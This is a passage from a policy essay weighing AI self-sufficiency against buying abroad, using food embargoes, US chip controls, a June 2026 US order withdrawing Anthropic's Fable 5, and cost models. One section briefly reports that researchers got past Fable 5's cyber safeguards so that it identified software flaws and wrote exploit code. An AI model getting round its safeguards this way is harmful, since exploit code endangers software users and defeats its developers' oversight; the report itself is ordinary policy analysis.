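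The choice between these dangers depends on how likely domination is compared with an accident, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Countries can reduce both to some extent by working together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, because ten countries that share a project add one competitor to the race instead of ten. A joint project among middle powers could therefore give them a counterweight to the United States and China with less risk of racing than separate national projects, if its members could agree on how to run it.

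Domestic AI capacity may also give dependent states some influence over safety rules. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a buyer with a better alternative has to concede less. A government that could fall back on domestic AI might insist on safety tests for a foreign model, or criticise an American decision, with less fear of losing access. A government might also use this bargaining power to demand weaker rules, so the argument works only for governments that care about safety.

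A country can have a say in how AI is governed without a full domestic supply chain. The Netherlands has a say through ASML, and South Korea through SK Hynix and Samsung, because no scheme to track new chips would work well without their cooperation. A country that makes neither chips nor chip-making machines could still build an institute to test models, and the results might influence other governments.

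Finally, most sovereign AI projects are too small to compete in a race. Woodward and Rogoyski find that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models. The EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 processors each, while Colossus 2, a data centre owned by the American company SpaceXAI, has about 550,000.

The race model supports this point when teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the next most capable team, divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.2 doesn't change that risk, but adding one with a capability of 0.8 would lower the leader's safety to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90%.

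The argument that self-sufficiency feeds a race is strongest for China, which is already close behind the United States, and would apply to a joint European project if it ever came close. It is weak for a country that adapts an open-weight model to its own language. A project too small to create a third competitor can still feed the race if it strengthens one of the two leaders, for example by giving the United States more computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of sovereign AI projects in which about 70% have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners, and in return has accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

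## How often suppliers cut buyers off

All four positions depend partly on how often suppliers stop selling and how much harm that does. Food importers can learn from many decades of cases, while AI buyers have about four years of American chip controls, aimed mainly at China, and one short ban on two models.

### Three food cut-offs

On 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, US president Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had permission to buy 25 million tonnes from the United States that year, mostly as animal feed, and Carter let through only the 8 million that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to make up the difference. Argentina refused to join them and sold grain to the Soviet Union at a premium.

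The Soviet Union still imported about 30 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 1980 and about 34 million the year after. The American share fell from around half to a quarter, while Argentina's sales roughly doubled to 11 million tonnes. Canada's doubled too, despite its promise. Much of the trade was rerouted, as American exporters sold to the customers that Argentina had neglected. Soviet citizens had less meat than planners intended, partly because of poor harvests, but nobody starved because of the embargo. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, ended it on 24 April 1981, after almost 16 months.

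The blockade of Qatar cut off a trade route as well as suppliers. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Saudi Arabia also shut Qatar's only land border, which about 40% of Qatar's food had crossed, including most of its fresh milk. Shoppers emptied some supermarket shelves on the first day, but Turkey and Iran were flying in food within days, and shipping companies that had used Dubai switched to ports in Oman. Food prices rose by about 4% in July.

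That same month a Qatari company, Baladna, began flying in dairy cows. Qatar had produced less than 30% of its own dairy before the blockade, and by 2019 it was exporting some. The neighbours reopened the border in January 2021, after three years and seven months. In the first weeks Qatar relied on new foreign suppliers and the money to pay them, and home production helped only later in the blockade.

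India's rice restrictions affected far more people. India supplies about 40% of the world's rice exports. In September 2022 it banned exports of broken rice, a cheap grade popular in West Africa, and taxed exports of some other kinds at 20%. On 20 July 2023, with food prices rising and an election less than a year away, it also banned exports of ordinary white rice, which made up about a quarter of its rice exports. A month later it also taxed exports of parboiled rice.

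India's total rice exports fell from about 22 million tonnes in 2022 to about 18 million in 2023, a drop equal to roughly 7% of world trade. The effect on prices was much larger. The price of Thai rice, a common benchmark, rose by about a fifth within weeks, to its highest level in 15 years. In the Philippines, rice cost 24% more in March 2024 than a year earlier. Importers could still find rice, but poor households had to pay more for it or eat less.

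India did make exceptions for governments that asked, including sales of 295,000 tonnes to the Philippines and 110,000 to Singapore. It lifted the white rice ban in September 2024, after 14 months, when state granaries were full and farmers expected a good harvest. Prices then fell sharply.

### How much food trade is usually at risk

The International Food Policy Research Institute estimated that export restrictions covered about 17% of the calories traded worldwide at their peak in 2022, close to the level of 2007–08. The peak in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, was about 8%. These figures include taxes and licence requirements as well as bans, so they overstate the share of food that buyers could not get.

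Most governments lifted their 2020 restrictions within months. In 2022 Indonesia banned palm oil exports for about three weeks, but India banned most wheat exports that spring and kept the ban for more than three years. An importer can expect a wave of restrictions every several years, and most restrictions last from a few weeks to about a year.

Governments mostly restrict food exports to keep prices down at home. These restrictions rarely target particular countries, and governments have little reason to keep them after a good harvest. Embargoes meant to punish one country are less common and can continue even after a good harvest.

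### Eighteen days in June

The American order against Anthropic came three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence.

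Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals covered those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department gave no specific details of its security concern.

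The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never before extended one to every foreigner.

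Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the new models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June the department sent a second letter that partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. It exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the terms quoted by Tech Policy Press. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5, the model that most foreign customers used, stayed offline.

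The government ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the order ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5, the stronger model, only to some American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its international partners. Allied organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to defend their networks therefore faced an interruption longer than the 18 days usually cited.

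Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to their safeguards.

### The disputed reasons

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

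The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the method allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

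If Anthropic's test results are correct, the order did little to protect anyone, because foreign attackers could have used a model that the US government did not control. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's.

Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other explanations given at the time. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The other was that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein adds some support for the second, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But Graylin and Rosenwasser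 (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that by 1 July the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

If the cause was a quarrel with one company, a foreign buyer could avoid much of the risk by buying from another American company. If the cause was the model's ability to help attackers, every frontier model carries the risk, and each new generation probably carries more of it. The restrictions on OpenAI make the second explanation more likely.

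Neither explanation has much to do with Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a mistaken one, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. That seems right, since Americans lost access too. But a buyer loses access to the models even if nobody meant to harm it.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets the department act when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which does not readily explain why the order barred Canadians.

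Lawyers also doubt that using a model counts as an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. Buyers have to assume that the government could issue a similar order again unless a court or Congress rules that out.

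### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted AI chips for much longer than AI models. The table draws on Woodward and Rogoyski and on three law firms: Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg; Baker McKenzie; and Morrison Foerster, whose *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses the latest rule.

| Date | Change | Main countries affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment | China |
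| November 2023 | Equipment licences for 21 more countries, and chip licences for Chinese companies wherever they operate | China and other countries under US arms embargoes |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on computing power for most countries and controls on model parameters | Most of the world, though the main parts never took effect |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions instead of presumed refusal for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | China (a relaxation) |
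| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | China, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to rationing chips among friendly countries. It gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped most others, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Poland had faced a cap for four months and then faced none, though it had done nothing to cause either decision.

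Governments also bargain over such restrictions. In November 2025 the United States suspended, for one year, a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Countries that buy from both depended on the outcome but had no part in the deal.

The November 2026 rule closed a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent in other countries the top Nvidia chips they could not easily import. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is enough to run several copies of a large model such as Kimi K3, but far too little to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit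 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also affects buyers with no Chinese customers. Companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips, unless they are American-owned and meet certain conditions, because American officials fear that chips will be diverted to China. The American government can therefore decide whether an Indonesian company may expand its own data centre with these chips.

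The rule affected Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, almost immediately. Earlier in November, Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In the week the United States announced the rule, it dropped a plan to use chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing.

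That is a forecast from people close to the company, and the rule is not the only thing slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Still, if Moonshot slowed down, countries that rely on its open-weight models would have weaker reserves, including some countries that Washington has no dispute with.

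### The two records compared

| Cut-off | Warning to buyers | Duration | Treatment of allies | Other sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American grain, 1980 | None | Almost 16 months | Not affected | Several, led by Argentina |
| Blockade of Qatar, 2017 | None | 3 years 7 months | Aimed at a fellow member of the Gulf's regional bloc | Turkey and Iran, within days |
| Indian white rice, 2023 | None | 14 months | Some exceptions for governments that asked | Thailand, Vietnam and Pakistan, at higher prices |
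| Fable 5, 2026 | None | 18 days | No exceptions | Somewhat weaker models, immediately |
| Advanced American chips to China, from 2022 | Days to months | Over four years so far | Mostly spared, though some partners now need licences | Few, with weaker chips |

Foreign customers had no warning in June, but Anthropic may have had some. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had first asked the company to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Customers who want more notice could ask suppliers to tell them about such requests, though a government may insist on secrecy.

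A government can both cut off and restore access to an AI model faster than it can food supplies. When India banned rice exports, importers still had rice in warehouses and on ships, so they had weeks to look for other sellers. Users of Fable 5 had hours at most, but the model was back the day after the order ended. Restoring a grain trade requires new contracts and ships. A chip cutoff is slow to affect buyers because they keep the chips they have, but they may also wait a long time for more after it ends.

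Food importers could usually buy much the same product from someone else. AI buyers had fair substitutes for Fable 5, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that anyone could run it regardless of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". The order can have changed only the timing and advertising of these launches, which Graylin and Rosenwasser treat as responses to it, because models can't be trained overnight.

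Many developers had already moved away from American models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets them switch between models, Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, up from less than 2% of all traffic in late 2024. Its users have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a ministry could change models.

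Chips are the AI input most like a food import with only one seller, yet a cut-off does not necessarily stop progress. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. But China has a large chip industry of its own and could rent American chips abroad until last month. A smaller country under the same controls would have had neither advantage.

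### What one case can tell a buyer

The June order is the only case of a government withdrawing a leading AI model from allied countries. Commercial use of such models dates roughly from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so there has been one case in about four years. If cut-offs happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every nine months to one every 160 years.

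That range, which rests on one case, is too wide to show whether buying abroad is cheaper overall. In the earlier example, buying abroad saved €1 billion a year and a cut-off cost €20 billion, so trade was cheaper only if cut-offs came less often than once every 20 years.

It is also unclear which cases to count. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another American developer, at the government's request, released its new models only to a small group of partners at first. If that counts as a second cut-off, the range becomes one every seven months to one every 17 years, and home production is cheaper throughout that range. Because one doubtful case changes the conclusion so much, the conclusion deserves little weight.

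The harm from each cut-off matters more. Losing a three-day-old model for 18 days, with older ones still available, probably cost most countries far less than €20 billion. If a cut-off like that costs €500 million, trade is cheaper than domestic production if there are fewer than two a year. The June order is therefore weak evidence for producing frontier models at home, even if similar orders become common.

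The AI record also contains almost no evidence about a long cut-off during a war or a serious dispute between allies, which is what defence planners worry about most. The food record can help a little. Its cut-offs lasted from three weeks to more than three years, and the longest came from political quarrels or from governments protecting their own consumers. Nothing in the AI record rules out cut-offs of the same length.

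There have been so few cases that buyers can learn more from what has changed since June than from the number of cases. The United States has used a power for the first time, and it will have more reasons to use it again as models become more useful to attackers. But an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews before companies release their most capable models, and Anthropic has promised to take part in such testing. If officials object before release, foreign buyers should see fewer sudden withdrawals and more late launches. A late launch disrupts buyers much less than a withdrawal, because nobody relies on the model yet.

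### Suppliers' need to keep selling

Lost sales have repeatedly pushed suppliers to end or soften cut-offs. During the 1980 grain embargo, the American government spent billions of dollars taking over contracts and supporting farm prices, but farmers still resented it. Farm exporters had enough political influence that in 1981 Congress required compensation for farmers if a future embargo singled out their products. This would make another grain embargo more expensive for the government.

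Chipmakers have similar influence. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. By August the administration had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200. China then discouraged its own companies from buying the H200, to create demand for Chinese chips. A buyer that has been cut off several times may not return when the supplier wants to sell again.

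Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle. Bove notes that it was preparing to go public, and investors would pay less for a company whose products the government might switch off at any time. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick end too, because a long ban could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European and Asian customers began looking for "less erratic" sources.

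This restraint is weaker when a supplier can easily find other customers. While computing is scarce, a chipmaker that loses one foreign buyer can often sell the same chips to another. The November rule is an early test. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October. If the loss of Chinese demand caused all of that fall, the rule has cost the chips' owners some money, but not enough to make them desperate for its repeal.

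The size of the buyer also matters. An American company would lobby hard against losing the whole European market, but losing a small country's business would barely affect it. Small countries are safer when the US government can't easily restrict sales to them without also restricting sales to a larger market, as is usually the case for EU members.

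## What self-sufficiency costs and when it pays

The evidence on what self-sufficiency costs is better than the evidence on how often AI suppliers will cut buyers off, because the AI record is too short to show that. Governments have set targets for home-grown food for half a century, and several spent heavily on targets that they missed or later dropped. Their targets for chips and computing are newer and already look hard to meet.

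### Four food targets

In the early 1980s the Saudi government paid farmers about $1,000 for a tonne of wheat, when the world price was below $200. The harvest grew from about 140,000 tonnes in 1980 to about 4 million in 1992. That was roughly twice what Saudi Arabia ate, and it exported the surplus at a loss.

The programme also used up water that Saudi Arabia can't replace. Elie Elhadj, who studied it, estimated that Saudi farms used 300 billion cubic metres of water between 1980 and 1999, more than five years of the Nile's flow into Egypt. Most of it came from aquifers that rain hardly refills. In 2008 the government decided to phase out its wheat purchases by an eighth a year, and it ended them in 2016. Many large farms switched to growing alfalfa for dairy cattle. Alfalfa needs several times as much water per hectare as wheat, so the government had to restrict fodder crops as well. It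 has since resumed buying some local wheat. The government subsidised wheat by the tonne and farmers paid almost nothing for water, so the country met its target by depleting the aquifers that future harvests depended on.

Japan's main target is for its calorie self-sufficiency ratio, which the government aimed in 2000 to raise from 40% to 45% by 2010. It missed, aimed for 50% by 2020, and then went back to 45%, first by 2025 and now by 2030. From 2010 to 2024 the ratio stayed between 37% and 39%, although government support made up about 40% of farmers' receipts in the late 2010s, more than twice the average for rich countries.

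Japan's calorie self-sufficiency ratio fell mainly because Japanese people changed what they ate. They eat less than half as much rice per person as in the early 1960s, and more meat, oil and bread, which depend on imported crops. From the early 1970s until 2018, the government also paid farmers to grow less table rice to keep its price up, which made the calorie target harder to reach. Vegetables add little to the ratio because they are low in calories. Measured by value instead, Japan produces a little over 60% of its food.

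The agriculture ministry also estimates what Japan's fields could produce if imports stopped. The fields could provide enough calories if farmers switched mainly to potatoes and sweet potatoes, but not if they grew mainly rice and wheat. This estimate is a better guide to how the country would cope with a blockade than the ordinary self-sufficiency ratio, which reflects what farmers grow while imports are cheap.

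In 2019 Singapore, which has almost no farmland, set out to produce 30% of its nutritional needs by 2030. It offered grants for high-tech farms, but energy and labour were expensive and imported vegetables stayed cheaper. Several indoor farms closed. By 2024 local farms supplied 34% of the country's eggs, 6% of its seafood and only 3% of its vegetables. In November 2025 the government replaced the goal with two for 2035. By then, local farms should supply 20% of the country's fibre (from foods such as leafy vegetables and mushrooms) and 30% of its protein (from foods such as eggs and seafood), up from 8% and 26% in 2024. The old goal had combined all nutrition in one number, so officials could not easily use it to decide which foods were worth the expense.

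China kept a self-sufficiency goal for cereals but dropped it for soybeans. Its 1996 target of 95% self-sufficiency covered grain, which by China's definition includes soybeans. As people ate more meat, farms needed far more soybeans for feed, and in 2013 the leadership narrowed the goal to basic self-sufficiency in cereals and absolute security in rice and wheat. In 2024 China grew about 21 million tonnes of soybeans and imported about 105 million, so it was about 17% self-sufficient. At Chinese yields of around 2 tonnes per hectare, growing the imported beans at home would take over 50 million hectares, or about 40% of the country's farmland.

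Protecting even the favoured crops was expensive. From 2007 to 2016 the state bought maize at fixed prices that rose well above the world price. Farmers planted more maize, feed mills switched to imported sorghum and barley, and government stocks passed 200 million tonnes, about a year's use, before the scheme ended.

### Europe's share of the world's chips

The EU aims to make at least 20% of the world's chips, measured by value, by 2030, according to the Council of the EU. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) says the EU is highly unlikely to meet this target. Europe's share was 9.8% in 2022. EUbusiness reports that the European Commission forecasts a share of only 11.7% in 2030.

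Even that small gain would take a lot of new production capacity, because the market is growing. If the world market doubled between 2022 and 2030, European output would have to grow 2.4-fold to reach a share of 11.7% and fourfold to reach 20%.

The auditors expected about €86 billion of funding for the strategy in 2021–27, half of it private. The EU manages only about €4.5 billion of this, so the target depends mostly on national governments and companies. By comparison, the world's leading chipmakers planned to invest around €405 billion in 2020–23 alone. European funding is concentrated in a few large projects, so one failure sets back the whole plan. Intel cancelled the largest project, a €30 billion factory complex in Magdeburg, Germany, in July 2025.

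Counting by value also understates the importance of cheap parts. In October 2025 China blocked exports of cheap chips that the Dutch company Nexperia made there, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers as far away as North America had to cut production because they lacked parts that cost a few cents each. A single expensive AI processor adds as much to a country's share of world production by value as many thousands of those chips. A government that wanted to protect its car industry would do better to count how many weeks its factories could keep running if imports stopped.

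### Fifteen per cent of the world's computing

In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission will review his recommendations. A group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same figure in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*, 2026). *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (B.T., Denmark, 2026) puts Europe's current share of AI computing below 5%.

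To triple its share of the world's computing capacity in four years, Europe would have to far more than triple its own capacity, because the world's total is growing too. If that total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times as large in four years, and Europe would need about 117 times the capacity it has now. If the total only doubles each year, Europe would still need 48 times its current capacity.

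The money planned so far doesn't match the 15% target. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on computing. Fifteen per cent of that is almost $100 billion. The Commission's estimate of €200 billion for data centres by 2036 is about €20 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the American companies also build in Europe, and a target that counts computing by location would include those data centres. But Europe could then reach 15% and still depend on American companies.

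Public money has so far played a small part. According to *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026), European investment in supercomputers and the EU's 19 "AI Factories" should reach about €10 billion for 2021–27. Kapoor argues that the public also pays through the electricity grid and gets few jobs in return. One planned German data centre would use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people.

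A data centre may pay for itself, unlike a wheat field in the desert. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European think tank ECFR, calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 in Europe in 2025, and that renting out the newest AI chips could bring in about $8,540 for each megawatt-hour they use, at Amazon's list prices. The profit would be smaller than these figures suggest, because the chips cost far more than the electricity and large customers pay less than list prices. But if a domestic data centre can find enough customers, the country gets some protection at little or no extra cost.

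Water is a smaller obstacle to domestic compute than it was to Saudi wheat. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 AI chips in the United Arab Emirates. Cooled by evaporating water, the cluster would use 34 million litres a year. Cooled by immersing the chips in liquid, it would use less than 2% of that. At the world average of about 1,800 cubic metres of water per tonne of wheat, 34 million litres would grow 19 tonnes. Even 5 gigawatts of chips cooled by evaporation would use only as much water as growing about 73,000 tonnes of wheat, under 2% of the Saudi harvest of 1992.

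Electricity makes a bigger difference. In the same model, the cluster would cause 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year on Bangladesh's grid and 412 tonnes on Sweden's. Syed and colleagues also point out that in a country with power cuts, every megawatt a data centre uses is unavailable to homes and hospitals.

### The premium for chips made at home

A chip factory in a rich country costs more to run than one in Asia, but not prohibitively more. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that building a new chip factory and running it for ten years cost 25–50% more in the United States than in the main Asian locations. They attributed 40–70% of the difference to foreign subsidies. Lisa Su, the head of the American chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona cost 5–20% more than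 the same chips from Taiwan.

Making everything at home is much more expensive. In 2021 the same two organisations estimated what would happen if every region made all the chips it used, along with the machines and materials needed to make them. It would take at least $1 trillion of upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The trade body was then asking Congress for subsidies while opposing trade barriers, so both estimates suited its case. Even so, the estimate for full self-sufficiency may be too low for AI, because it assumes that each region could learn to make chips as good as the ones it imports.

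### What China has achieved

China has come closest to testing that assumption. American export controls pushed it to speed up its effort to make its own chips, and by 2025 domestic companies supplied nearly 41% of its AI chip market, according to Chan. Before 2023 Nvidia had supplied at least 90%.

Part of that rise comes from falling imports. A country that makes 1 chip for every 9 it imports has a self-sufficiency ratio of 10%. If its imports fall to 1.5 and its production stays the same, the ratio rises to 40%, even though the country has far fewer chips in total. China did make more chips, but it also lost access to most of the ones it wanted to buy.

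Epoch AI compares what Huawei and Nvidia will produce in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power).

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (thousand trillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
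| Memory speed of that chip (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does much less, so their total processing power is under 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chips also provide about 3.4 times as much processing per dollar. The two companies are level on memory speed per dollar, and some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can process data. Epoch AI assumed Huawei's prices, and the comparison doesn't include software, where Nvidia is ahead.

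Researchers disagree about what limits Huawei's chip output. In April Chan blamed a shortage of factories able to make advanced processors. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei needed. Epoch AI blames a shortage of fast memory, which fits SemiAnalysis' estimate better. It thinks about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

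*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Epoch AI study estimates how much power the buildings could use from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, and which chips are inside from Huawei's sales figures. It puts the chips at about 105,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

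The Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. One or two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

Pursuing self-sufficiency also leaves China with less computing power than it could import. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Beijing has nonetheless discouraged companies from buying them. Chinese developers have still produced models only a few months behind the best American ones, partly by writing more efficient software and renting chips abroad. Weak domestic chips have therefore held China back less than the hardware figures suggest, but few other countries that might pursue self-sufficiency have as many engineers or as large a market.

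Other countries can't easily share the results. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### The cost of a frontier model

Companies no longer publish what they spend on training, so outsiders must estimate it. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips and electricity for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run in December 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. Starting instead from Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, the same growth rate gives about $1.7 billion.

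A reasonable guess for the cost of a new frontier model's final training run is therefore $1 billion to $2 billion, but the growth rate is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski say that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, which would put the cost of a successor to GPT-4 between $0.5 billion and $4.4 billion. The final run is only part of the total cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments.

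A country that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to spend more each year. If its first model cost $1.5 billion and each year's successor cost 2.4 times as much, the first four models would cost about $34 billion in total. Matching last year's frontier is much cheaper, because better methods and chips quickly reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

### Self-sufficiency as insurance

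These costs may still be worth paying, much as a household pays for fire insurance and hopes never to use it. Suppose self-sufficiency costs *c* a year more than buying abroad. A cut-off would cause a loss of *L*, and home production would avert a fraction *f* of it. If the yearly probability of a cut-off is *p*, home production saves *pfL* a year on average, so it pays when

*p* > *c* / (*fL*)

If a country could grow an extra 2.5 million tonnes of wheat a year for €60 a tonne more than imports cost, *c* would be €150 million. If a cut-off would cause a loss of €6 billion and the extra wheat would avert half of it, growing the wheat pays when *p* is above 150 / (0.5 × 6,000), or 5%, which is equivalent to one cut-off in 20 years.

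For AI, suppose a short cut-off like the one in June 2026 causes a loss of €500 million, and a long one during a crisis causes a loss of €20 billion. A domestic fallback that runs open-weight models costs €50 million a year and averts 40% of the loss. A national frontier programme costs €2 billion a year, enough for roughly one training run and little else, and averts 60%. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

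| Policy and type of cut-off | *c* | *f* | *L* | Pays if cut-offs are more frequent than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat on good land | €150 million | 0.5 | €6 billion | One in 20 years |
| Wheat in a desert, at €800 a tonne extra | €2 billion | 0.5 | €6 billion | Two in 3 years |
| AI fallback, short cut-off | €50 million | 0.4 | €500 million | One in 4 years |
| AI fallback, long cut-off | €50 million | 0.4 | €20 billion | One in 160 years |
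| Frontier programme, short cut-off | €2 billion | 0.6 | €500 million | Six or seven a year |
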